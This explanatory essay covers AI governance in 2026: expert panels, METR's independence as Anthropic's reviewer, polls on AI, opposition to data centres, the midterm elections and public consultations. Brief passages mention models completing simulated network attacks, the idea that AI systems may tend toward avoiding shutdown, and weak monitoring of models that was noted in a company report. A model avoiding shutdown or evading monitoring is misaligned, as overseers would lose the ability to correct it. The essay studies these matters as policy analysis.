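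The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so Americans can hold at most 5 percent of the seats, although American companies make most of the leading models. This limit gives countries that only use AI a say in how the panel describes the evidence, but it also restricts how many members have firsthand knowledge of how leading models are developed.

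Neither body can make a company disclose anything, and a yearly report goes out of date quickly. When the February 2026 edition came out, no model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The first did so in April, and by December two had beaten Zero Energy, so a government still relying on that edition would have had a badly outdated view of cyber risk.

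Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, counted the members of two earlier advisory groups: the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which proposed the new scientific panel, and a working party on AI governance at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. For comparison, they counted the people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential people in AI.

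| | People counted | Academia | Government | Industry | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body | 39 | 41% | 31% | 7% | 51% |
| OECD working party | 14 | not given | 71% | 22% | 57% |
| *Time* list | 100 | 19% | not given | 31% | 39% |

The UN body drew 95 percent of its members from outside Silicon Valley. Because few of them work in industry, AI companies are unlikely to control the body directly. But a member's main job is only a rough guide to independence, because a professor can have a company's research grant, consult for it or own its shares. A member's sector also doesn't show their field. An academic on such a panel may be a lawyer or a computer scientist, and may know little about the other field.

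Strong opinions, such as Bengio's call for safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies, can raise doubts about independence too. He has no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the risks, but a government that dislikes his views could use them as an excuse to ignore the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs. Having many authors and publishing their disagreements protects the report better than looking for a chair with no opinions.

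Balancing a panel by gender or ethnicity does not make it representative of public opinion either. Moreira and colleagues compared the views of people on the *Time* list with those of 330 Americans. Academics on the list were closer to the public than the others on it, but women and people of colour on the list often disagreed with the same groups in the public. The comparison is rough because the researchers took the listed people's views from magazine interviews and the public's from a purpose-built website.

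### Why most AI researchers do none of this

METR has about 35 employees, and the panels involve a few hundred people at most. Tens of thousands of researchers publish on AI, and many of them have the mathematical background for safety work, so it is surprising that so few are involved.

AI experts disagree about risk partly because they specialise. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Yet 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts.

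That last result has at least two explanations. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may see no reason to read them. The sample is also small, and people chose whether to answer. Even in a random sample of this size, the 21 percent would be uncertain by about eight points either way. Some respondents may also have thought carefully about machines resisting shutdown without having heard the technical term. Still, the survey is decent evidence that AI experts are not necessarily experts on AI's risks. In Bonomi's terms, someone who designs image-recognition systems is a specialist in a neighbouring field.

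Concern alone has not led many researchers to work on AI safety. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and about 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But only about 2 percent of AI papers between 2017 and 2022 dealt with safety, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University. Researchers can want more safety research without giving up their own subjects to do it. The size of the gap between concern and work is uncertain, because the two figures cover different periods and the definition of safety research is debatable.

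Spending time reviewing a company's risk report can hurt a researcher's career. Universities mostly hire and promote people for publications, and a confidential review may produce nothing she can publish. If she writes four papers a year, a month of reviewing takes about a third of the time she would spend on one paper. Everyone benefits from the review, including rivals who spent the month on their own work. Researchers face the same free-rider problem as citizens, but an expert's contribution is more likely to make a difference because so few others could replace her.

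Industry pay draws away many of the people best placed to help. In 2022 about 71 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry and 20 percent in universities, according to the 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index*. Those who join a leading developer learn a great deal about advanced models, but they also sign confidentiality agreements and often receive shares in the company.

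Researchers who stay in universities can speak freely, but they usually see only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on. They can download open models, but running the largest ones takes more computing power than most university groups have. They can review a company's unpublished safety evidence only if the company invites them.

It is difficult to say which of these obstacles matters most, because surveys tend to ask researchers how dangerous they think AI is, and there is little good data on whether they would test models or advise a government. A useful survey would ask whether researchers would take on specific tasks, such as spending two weeks reviewing a safety report, and would vary the pay, the right to publish and the access offered. Grace's survey also predates the incidents and resignations of 2026, which may have made more people willing to do this work.

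### Whether experts who depend on companies can be independent

The harshest critic of METR's new role, the blogger SE Gyges (2026), argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says such ties would often disqualify an accountant from auditing a firm. METR accepts no payment from AI companies but does accept free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof.

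One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). In response to concerns about such ties, AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating those companies' models.

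METR's published work is some evidence against the charge. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have called its report far from adequate, or said publicly that the company had removed most of the key evidence. However, in all three of the 2026 reviews described here, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. Anthropic may have been right each time, or a dependent reviewer may feel free to criticise the methods but hesitate to reject the conclusion. We can't tell which from the reviews, because no reviewer without such ties has judged the same evidence.

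A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' dependence on the companies they check can matter. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), instead assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. METR is less dependent than the ordinary Gujarat auditors because Anthropic does not pay it, though Anthropic did choose it. Rechecking would also be much harder for AI, because no instrument can measure misalignment the way a probe measures smoke.

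Even unbiased evaluators will miss things if their team is too small. Gyges points out that METR has 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while a company they evaluate has thousands.

Guaranteed access is the most direct remedy for reviewers' dependence on companies, because reviewers can then be critical without fear of losing the next invitation. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but its arrangement is voluntary, while a bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave. Several companies have also pledged, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to work with outside evaluators. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that such efforts were good but rested only on the companies' goodwill. In the EU, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate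 it, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

Public funding would mean that evaluators no longer need free model use or donors with shares in AI companies. It wouldn't secure access, though. Taxpayers fund AISI, but it still tests unreleased models only when developers agree. A levy on large developers, with a public body assigning the evaluators, would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

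Researchers who test AI models without a company's invitation need legal protection. Trying to make a model misbehave may break its terms of use, and they can lose their accounts or be sued for it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. This promise would be a small burden on the companies and would let many more academics do this testing. It would not give researchers access to unreleased models or internal logs, so it would not have helped uncover the weak monitoring that METR read about in Anthropic's private report.

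## Why public concern about AI seldom becomes action, and when it does

Most people will never test an AI model or review a company's risk report, but they can vote, sign petitions, join campaigns and march. Polls from autumn 2026 show that a majority of Americans are uneasy about AI. Their unease will affect what companies build only if they also give AI enough priority over other demands on their time, find something to do about it, and direct that action at someone with the power to respond.

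Most people who are concerned about AI don't act on that concern. The United States has about 267 million adults, so if 64 percent think AI is developing too fast, that is about 170 million people. A well-known petition of October 2025 to prohibit AI that far surpasses humans had a little over 100,000 signatures worldwide by the end of that year. Even if every signer was American, fewer than one in a thousand of those 170 million people signed it.

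### What people say they want

In a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was too fast, but majorities of both did, at 76 and 54 percent.

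Navigator Research, a polling project that serves progressive groups, asked about rules instead of speed. In October, 66 percent of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less, according to its report *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even among respondents who said they love the technology, 57 percent wanted more regulation.

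In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters the same month, 84 percent saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Fewer said this of foreign competition (74 percent), large companies (73 percent) or illegal immigration (60 percent), as reported in 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the poll. The summary adds that 62 percent feared AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future. In a Harris poll for a Harvard research centre, 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

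These sponsors have different interests, and all found majorities for caution, so one sponsor's bias can't explain the result. But a cautious answer to a pollster requires no sacrifice. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. They didn't have to say how much economic growth, or how many useful products, they would give up for these goals.

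Americans are also more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In the Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), 50 percent of people in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 34 percent in the median country and 16 percent in South Korea. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) that 72 percent would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62 percent about two years earlier. Both surveys predate the incidents and resignations of 2026, so they probably understate today's concern.

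### How high AI ranks

The priority people give AI relative to other issues has risen quickly from a low start. Navigator Research asks people to choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. In December 2025, 7 percent chose AI. That share rose to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, about level with crime and taxes. Inflation and the cost of living stood at 61 percent, jobs and the economy at 44 and healthcare at 41.

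The rise was steepest after the attack on Hugging Face in July, in the same weeks as the resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI. An election campaign full of advertisements about data centres was also under way, and the monthly figures cannot be used to separate these causes.

AI looks much less important in some other polls, and much more important in others. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The sponsor, a new organisation that Alex Bores launched after losing his primary in Manhattan, would presumably have preferred AI to rank higher, which makes the result more believable.

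After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that 1 percent of voters said AI was what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But a majority told exit pollsters that data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The same article cites an October NBC News poll in which 3 percent called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country.

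| Poll | Sponsor or pollster | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit polls, November | News organisations | How much data centres mattered to your vote | Over half: a major factor or more |
| Navigator, October | Progressive polling project | Five priorities for the president and Congress | 21% include AI |
| NBC News, October | Broadcaster | The most important issue facing the country | 3% name AI data centres |
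| Cygnal, after the election | Republican polling firm | What drove your vote | 1% name AI |
| Survey of 1,502 voters, September | Alex Bores's organisation | How much you care about each of 13 issues | AI comes last |

All five results can be true at once. Suppose every voter ranked AI sixth out of 13 issues. Nobody would name it as the top issue or include it in a top five, yet every voter could still consider it a major factor. An exit poll that mentions data centres also reminds people of them, while people asked what drove their vote have to weigh data centres against every other issue.

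The choice of categories also affects the figures. A voter who is angry that a data centre has raised her electricity bill has to choose between "AI data centres" and "cost of living". Reason argues that much of the concern about data centres is therefore counted under living costs. This is plausible, but some of the anger at data centres may likewise be about prices.

Poll questions that allow only one answer show better than ratings what might make people switch candidates. In the Associated Press's November poll of voters, about four in ten chose the economy as the top issue and three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for everything else, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Ratings are more useful to a politician who wants to know which position would be unpopular. Few of Cygnal's respondents based their vote on AI, but when the firm asked which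 industries Democrats should now crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Ranking AI below other concerns can be reasonable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI, said in October that AI was not most Americans' main concern and should not be. Someone who can't pay her rent has good reason to put that first. But politicians usually give most of their attention to the issues the public ranks highest, so an issue in sixth place can go years without a new law even when most people support one.

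### Who worries and who acts

Navigator Research also asked whether people were more anxious or more hopeful about AI. Those who chose neither felt both equally or gave no clear answer.

| | More anxious | More hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 40% | 27% |
| Men | 34% | 35% |
| Women | 45% | 21% |
| Women with a college degree | 51% | 19% |
| Mothers | 46% | 21% |
| Fathers | 29% | 37% |
| Frequent users of AI | 26% | 40% |
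| People who seldom or never use it | 58% | 11% |

The largest gap in concern is between people who use AI often and people who don't. Using AI may reassure people, or anxious people may avoid it, and a single survey can't show which. Still, 62 percent of frequent users want more regulation.

Education has a less consistent effect. Women with degrees are more anxious about AI than women in general. But in a survey by the Rainey Center, an American think tank, 36 percent of voters with degrees were favourable to data centres, compared with 24 percent of other voters. Women were again much less favourable than men in that survey (20 against 39 percent). People with degrees may worry more about AI's effect on their own work, and less about data centres that are unlikely to be built near them.

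Young people were the most opposed to data centres in a poll of likely Pennsylvania voters reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Opposition was 83 percent among those aged 18 to 29, 71 percent among those aged 30 to 44, and lower among older voters, though still above half in every age group.

Older people are less worried but more likely to vote. According to the US Census Bureau, about two thirds of citizens aged 65 and over voted in the 2022 midterm elections, compared with under 30 percent of those aged 18 to 24. If Pennsylvanians voted at roughly these rates and non-voters had the same opinions as voters, 100 older citizens would cast at least 33 votes against data centres, and 100 young citizens about 23.

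National polls seldom report results by occupation, so most of the evidence on how concern about AI varies between occupations is anecdotal. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said at a *Newsweek* event that young union members in Michigan feared for the careers they were just starting. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, heard the same from students who are skilled programmers. If they want to act, the union members have an organisation that can bargain for them, while most American programmers have no union.

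Pollsters ask people what they think about AI much more often than what they have done about it. General research on political participation suggests that people who act have more money, education and organisational support than those who only worry. Nobody seems to have tested this properly for AI by asking a large sample of people whether they have written to a representative, gone to a hearing or given money.

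### Testing the four reasons for staying out

AI's low rank supports the first possible reason people don't take part, which is that they care more about other things. This explains a good deal, but the 21 percent of American adults who put AI among their top five issues still amount to about 56 million people. If one in a hundred of them went to a demonstration, there would be 560,000 demonstrators, far more than any protest about AI has drawn, so something else must also be keeping them from taking part.

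Lack of knowledge may be one reason concern seldom becomes action, since people can hardly object to a system they do not know exists. In 2025, Pew found that 47 percent of American adults had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 percent in 2022. But people who have heard of AI may still not recognise where it is used. In a Pew quiz in December 2022, only 30 percent recognised AI in all six everyday examples, such as a fitness tracker that analyses exercise. In the British survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 93 percent had heard of driverless cars, but only 18 percent knew that AI helps to assess who qualifies for welfare benefits.

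People with the least experience of AI are the most anxious about it, so ignorance does not make them indifferent. It may, however, affect which side they take. When the Rainey Center read voters a statement saying that modern data centres recycle water much as car washes do, 37 percent became more supportive and 6 percent became less so. Those voters had heard only one side of the argument, and the poll recorded only their immediate reaction. In Cygnal's focus groups, explaining that data centres run satellite navigation and Netflix did little to persuade some participants, who replied that both already worked well. Neither exercise measured whether people do more about AI after learning more about it.

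The evidence on whether people feel they have influence is less direct. In a 2025 report comparing the public with AI experts, Pew found that 59 percent of American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. In Britain, half the public said that decisions about AI did not reflect people like them. Mamo described voters who felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". These surveys did not ask whether people believed a vote or a letter would be useless, which is not quite the same as feeling powerless over technology. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that many people see nothing worth doing.

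Trust that others will handle AI explains the least about why concern seldom becomes action, at least in the United States. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, while 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 percent of voters thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54 percent said the same of Congress. Nearly three in four Americans thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

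People do have some confidence in others to regulate AI. When Navigator Research asked them to pick the three bodies they most trusted to do so, 48 percent included independent experts from outside government and industry, 33 percent a new federal agency, 21 percent AI companies and 21 percent an international organisation. Another 17 percent trusted none of those listed. But independent experts cannot block a release, and the new federal agency does not exist. The poll also shows only which bodies people prefer, and they may not trust them enough to stop worrying.

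Trust could matter more in other countries. Pew found that 89 percent of people in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent in the United States and 22 percent in Greece. If trust keeps people passive, worried Greeks should act more than equally worried Indians. Researchers could check this with a few survey questions on what people in each country have done about AI.

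### Why data centres brought people out

Opposition to data centres is the clearest case of concern turning into action. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that American voters' support for building data centres across the country fell from 65 percent in March 2025 to 36 percent by April 2026, while opposition rose from 14 to 53 percent. During those months, large construction projects became visible in many places, and local hearings made data centres a subject of everyday conversation.

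The participation formula suggests why people living near a proposed data centre are readier to act than people who worry about AI models. The residents can also take their objections to a town council with the power to refuse permission.

Opponents of data centres could also build on existing organisations. Developers looking for large sites went into rural America, where conservative ranchers and farmers joined left-leaning environmental groups in opposing them (Levy 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*). In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity challenged permits for wells that would supply a $165 billion data centre complex for Oracle and OpenAI. When a national group already employs lawyers, ranchers worried about their water don't have to find their own. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*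 (Mahoney 2026) notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting this battle for years.

Sources disagree about what bothers people most about data centres. According to Reason, it is the effect on electricity prices. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) describes an April 2026 poll in which the expected effect on community life mattered more. Mills reports that people in Cygnal's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. Persily thinks that a wider anxiety about AI and distrust of technology companies shape how people see the buildings, but he warns against treating the practical objections as irrational. So for some opponents, the data centre is the only part of the AI industry they can act against.

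By 2025 the opposition was affecting construction. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted 142 activist groups in 24 states and estimated that they had helped to block $18 billion of data centre projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. For comparison, Levy reports that five large technology companies expected to spend over $700 billion on American data centres in 2026.

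The local ballots of November 2026 were also concentrated, with 21 of the 41 in Ohio and seven in Illinois (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centres. A ban in Piqua or Urbana protects the people who live there, but the developer can apply in the next county. Unless many places adopt limits at once, local opposition affects where companies build more than how much they build.

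Some state governments have begun to close that gap. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, announced restrictions on data centres in August, during his re-election campaign. He said his views had changed as he listened to people in places such as Archbald, a small town where developers were building six data centre campuses. New York's governor approved the first statewide moratorium, according to *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that calls for a national one.

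### Artists, parents, unions, petitions and protests

Campaigns on other AI issues differ greatly in size and in what they ask of people. The table compares six examples, including the data centre votes.

| Campaign | Who took part | What it took to join | The harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre ballots, 2026 | Voters in 41 local contests | Minutes, for people already voting | Water, power bills, noise, land | Limits favoured in 40 contests |
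| Hollywood writers' strike, 2023 | About 11,500 writers | 148 days without work | Loss of work and credit | A contract limiting how studios use AI |
| British musicians' protest, 2025 | Over 1,000 musicians | Lending a name | Use of their work without payment | The government dropped its preferred policy |
| Parents against chatbot makers, 2024–25 | A few bereaved families, then advocacy groups | A lawsuit and public testimony | The death of a child | Limits on minors' use, and a California law |
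| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Over 100,000 signers | A minute online | A possible future catastrophe | No ban |
| PauseAI at Google DeepMind, 2025 | About 60 people | An afternoon in London | A late safety report | A critical letter from 60 politicians |

The number of participants poorly predicts what they achieve. The signers of the Statement on Superintelligence were the largest group in the table but achieved the least, while a handful of parents achieved a lot.

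The Hollywood writers could stop production, and they knew who could grant their demands. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, already had members, lawyers and a strike fund. It wanted higher pay as well as limits on AI, so it did not have to persuade 11,500 people to give up five months of income over AI alone. The resulting contract lets writers use AI if the company agrees, but studios cannot require them to use it or treat AI-generated text as source material in order to pay them less.

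The British musicians had much less power to halt anything, but they had famous names, record companies and sympathetic members of the House of Lords on their side. In February 2025, they released an album of recordings of empty studios to protest against a government plan that would have let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. In March 2026, the government said it no longer favoured that plan or any other. The protest was one of several pressures on the government, including thousands of written objections. The musicians did not get the strict licensing rules many of them wanted.

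A few parents succeeded in turning concern into action because the harm to their children was specific and terrible. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and in September 2025 she and other parents testified to a US Senate committee. Within two months, California passed a law on companion chatbots and Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company also faced regulators and several lawsuits, so legal risk may have influenced its decision as much as public anger did. The parents had to describe the worst event of their lives in public, which helps explain why so few people take part in this way.

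The Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence to call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. Signing took almost no effort, so a politician can learn little from a signature about how the signer will vote. It is also unclear who should act on the demand, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, and a single government could stop only the companies it has power over. An earlier letter from the institute, in March 2023, collected over 30,000 signatures for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the companies did not pause.

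Petitions can still be useful because worried people learn from them that others share their concern. The 2025 statement had signers as different as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Such a range of signers may make it easier for a cautious politician to speak up, though this effect is slow and hard to measure.

Street protests about AI itself have attracted far fewer people than petitions, which take less commitment. In June 2025, about 60 supporters of the campaign group PauseAI gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report. Two months later, 60 British politicians signed a letter making the same complaint. That September, a few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but neither company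 stopped its work. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a protest with a more local target, held at the Utah State Capitol in May 2026 against a data centre planned for one county.

A weakness of comparing these six campaigns is that famous campaigns are more likely to have succeeded. Many unions have presumably asked for limits on AI and got nothing, and many parents' complaints never reach a newspaper. Still, each successful campaign in the table, unlike the others, put a narrow demand to a body that could grant it and had some way to make refusal unpleasant, whether a strike, a lawsuit, a vote or embarrassment.

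### AI as a voting issue in November 2026

Campaigns in the American midterm elections thought concern about AI might also decide who holds office. They spent over $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to the Altoona Mirror's *AI data centers took beating in midterm elections* (2026). The total was about twice what AI companies, their executives and investors gave to political groups. Democrats then took control of Congress and won governorships in several states with many data centres, including Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

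Some winners said the data centre issue helped them. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to become Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, said that his promise to fight data centres was critical to his victory because ranchers everywhere feared for their water. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters in an exit poll by Hart Research for the advocacy group Climate Power. Tucker and Climate Power both have an interest in this explanation. The poll also doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote, because people who already support a party tend to prefer it on most issues.

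The exit polls are better evidence against a large effect. Most self-described Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Their opposition did not decide their vote. Republicans were also unpopular on almost everything else, so Democrats would probably have done well without the issue.

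Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. The advertisements may not have worked, or candidates may have used them mostly in difficult races. Reason also suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so a Democrat could no longer stand out by opposing them. Mamo noted that Shapiro, who won, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who lost, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

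If Reason is right, the public influenced AI policy even though AI decided few votes. A politician who fears losing even 2 percent of voters over an issue has reason to change position before the election. Once both candidates have done so, they no longer differ on the issue, and few voters will name it when a poll asks what drove their vote. Cygnal's 1 percent is therefore weak evidence that voters had no effect on policy, but good evidence that AI was not the main reason for the Democratic victory.

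This kind of influence has so far affected data centers more than AI models. According to PBS News' *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, reporters who followed the campaign found that neither party had a settled position on AI, so voters could not easily express a view on AI safety by choosing a party. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80 percent of Democratic voters and 61 percent of Republican voters wanted stricter rules, but Congress had still not passed a law regulating AI when the poll appeared.

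### Whether the public is apathetic or lacks a channel

Those who call the public apathetic can point out that very few Americans have written to a representative, answered a government consultation, given money to a campaign group or voted in a primary because of AI, though they could do all of these. Voters in Manhattan could have nominated a candidate best known for AI safety but chose someone else. AI's last place among 13 issues suggests that many people with firm opinions on AI do not care very much about it.

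The opposite view is that people had no worthwhile way to act until someone offered them one. Two years before the 2026 elections, few people had heard of a data centre. Once towns put data centres on the ballot, the votes were decisive, and Persily saw little difference between the results in Democratic and Republican areas. In the same month, 39 percent of the country may still have thought that neither party could handle AI. People who believe this have little reason to express their concern in an ordinary election.

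I would be too generous to the public to conclude that only the channel was missing.

Voting on a data centre takes a minute for someone already at the polls, so the ballots show only that many people will make a very small effort for a clear result. The same people might not spend an evening on a question about model safety. Mamo also warns against treating the local results as a national mandate, because some areas want the investment. The evidence best fits a moderate level of concern, strong enough to prompt action that is easy and likely to work, but not action that is slow and uncertain.

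A state could cheaply test whether people seldom act on their concern about AI because they lack interest or because they lack a channel for acting. It could add an advisory question to an ordinary ballot, such as whether someone other than the developer should check powerful AI models before release. Researchers could then compare how many voters left it blank with how many skipped other advisory questions. If most people skipped only the AI question, lack of interest would be the better explanation. If they answered it as readily as a question about roads or schools, the lack of a channel would look more important.

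One of the November measures, in a Wisconsin community, requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million, so residents no longer have to organise a new campaign each time a company proposes a data centre. The rule resembles level 4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, where the authorities do not choose whether to consult the public. It works because a building needs local permission before anyone can use it. A company can release an AI model to the whole country without such permission.

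## Who answers government consultations and what happens to the answers

Few people get to vote on AI models, but governments do ask for written views on how to govern them. These public consultations sit at the "consult" level of the IAP2 spectrum, so officials still make the decision. Views can get lost at every step: the government publishes a call, some people hear of it, a few of them write, officials sort and summarise the answers, and the policy changes or stays the same.

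A government's duty to consider and answer comments depends on the type of consultation. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires it to take comments and consider them before issuing the final version, and courts expect it to answer the significant ones. Most of the AI consultations described below were requests for information or discussion papers. These propose no rule, so officials are much freer to ignore the replies.

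### The call and who hears of it

Aaronson and Moreno compared three government consultations on AI. Australia consulted on responsible AI in 2023. In 2024, Colombia consulted on a draft roadmap for ethical AI, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, consulted on advanced models that anyone can download.

Colombia's science ministry ran its consultation from 29 January to 6 February. It had released the draft only two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the call. One respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry's social media post went out five days before the deadline.

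NTIA allowed five weeks for answers and took them online, by mail and by phone. But it asked 52 questions, and Aaronson (2025) found in *Talking to a Brick Wall* that most people concentrated on one or two. The agency's head announced the call in a speech at a Washington nonprofit and promoted it at a think tank six days before the deadline. The audience for such speeches is mostly people who work in policy. Aaronson found no sign of wider outreach, though she notes that the agency doesn't have to publish all its contacts.

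Australia allowed two months for submissions, published a discussion paper and held roundtables that reached 204 people. During that time, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used an algorithm to reclaim welfare payments. Australia received roughly one submission for every 52,000 inhabitants, compared with one for every 700,000 in Colombia and one for every million in the United States. The longer period, the extra effort and the scandal could each explain the difference, but three countries are too few to separate their effects.

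### Who writes

Australia received 510 submissions but published only 447, so the table covers those.

| | Australia (447) | United States (326) | Colombia (73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 (36%) | 241 (74%) | 1 (1%) |
| Companies | 106 (24%) | 30 (9%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities and think tanks | 66 (15%) | 25 (8%) | 42 (58%) |
| Nonprofits | 65 (15%) | 17 (5%) | 3 (4%) |
| Trade associations | 30 (7%) | 9 (3%) | not separate |
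| Government bodies and officials | 5 (1%) | 0 | 8 (11%) |
| Other | 14 (3%) | 4 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

The Colombian column looks odd because the form asked people which sector they worked in. A professor writing for herself was probably counted under academia, so the single "individual" doesn't mean that only one person wrote privately. Still, four in five respondents claimed expertise in education, research or innovation, so they were not a representative sample of Colombians.

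Individuals who respond to consultations are not necessarily typical members of the public. Many of the Americans who described themselves to NTIA were artists, engineers or others with a direct stake in the outcome, and very few wrote as consumers. A third of the individuals were anonymous, so nobody can check who they were.

A year later, in February 2025, the White House science office asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, a programme of government policy on AI. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the call, the office had 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. That is about thirty times as many as NTIA received.

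IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), a think tank's analysis of the responses, found that 9,313 of them, or about 93 percent, came from individuals. More than 90 percent of these were extremely short and negative, with no policy proposal. About 95 percent concerned copyright, many focusing on the effect on artists.

The Action Plan call was easier to answer than NTIA's 52 questions, and organisers seem to have made it easier still by supplying a template, which cuts the time needed to comment from hours to minutes. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) prints two letters about AI and copyright, one from an animation artist and the other from the owner of a small business serving the entertainment industry, that are identical except for a few details.

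Organisations sent far fewer responses but asked for much more. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations, an average of between six and seven each. Leading AI developers wrote mostly about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Advocacy groups focused on ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property.

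IFP treated the organisations' submissions as the ones most likely to contain substantive ideas, which makes sense for someone looking for proposals. But a submission that proposes nothing can still inform the government. For example, an illustrator might write three lines to say that she has lost half her clients since image generators appeared, an effect of AI that no developer is likely to report.

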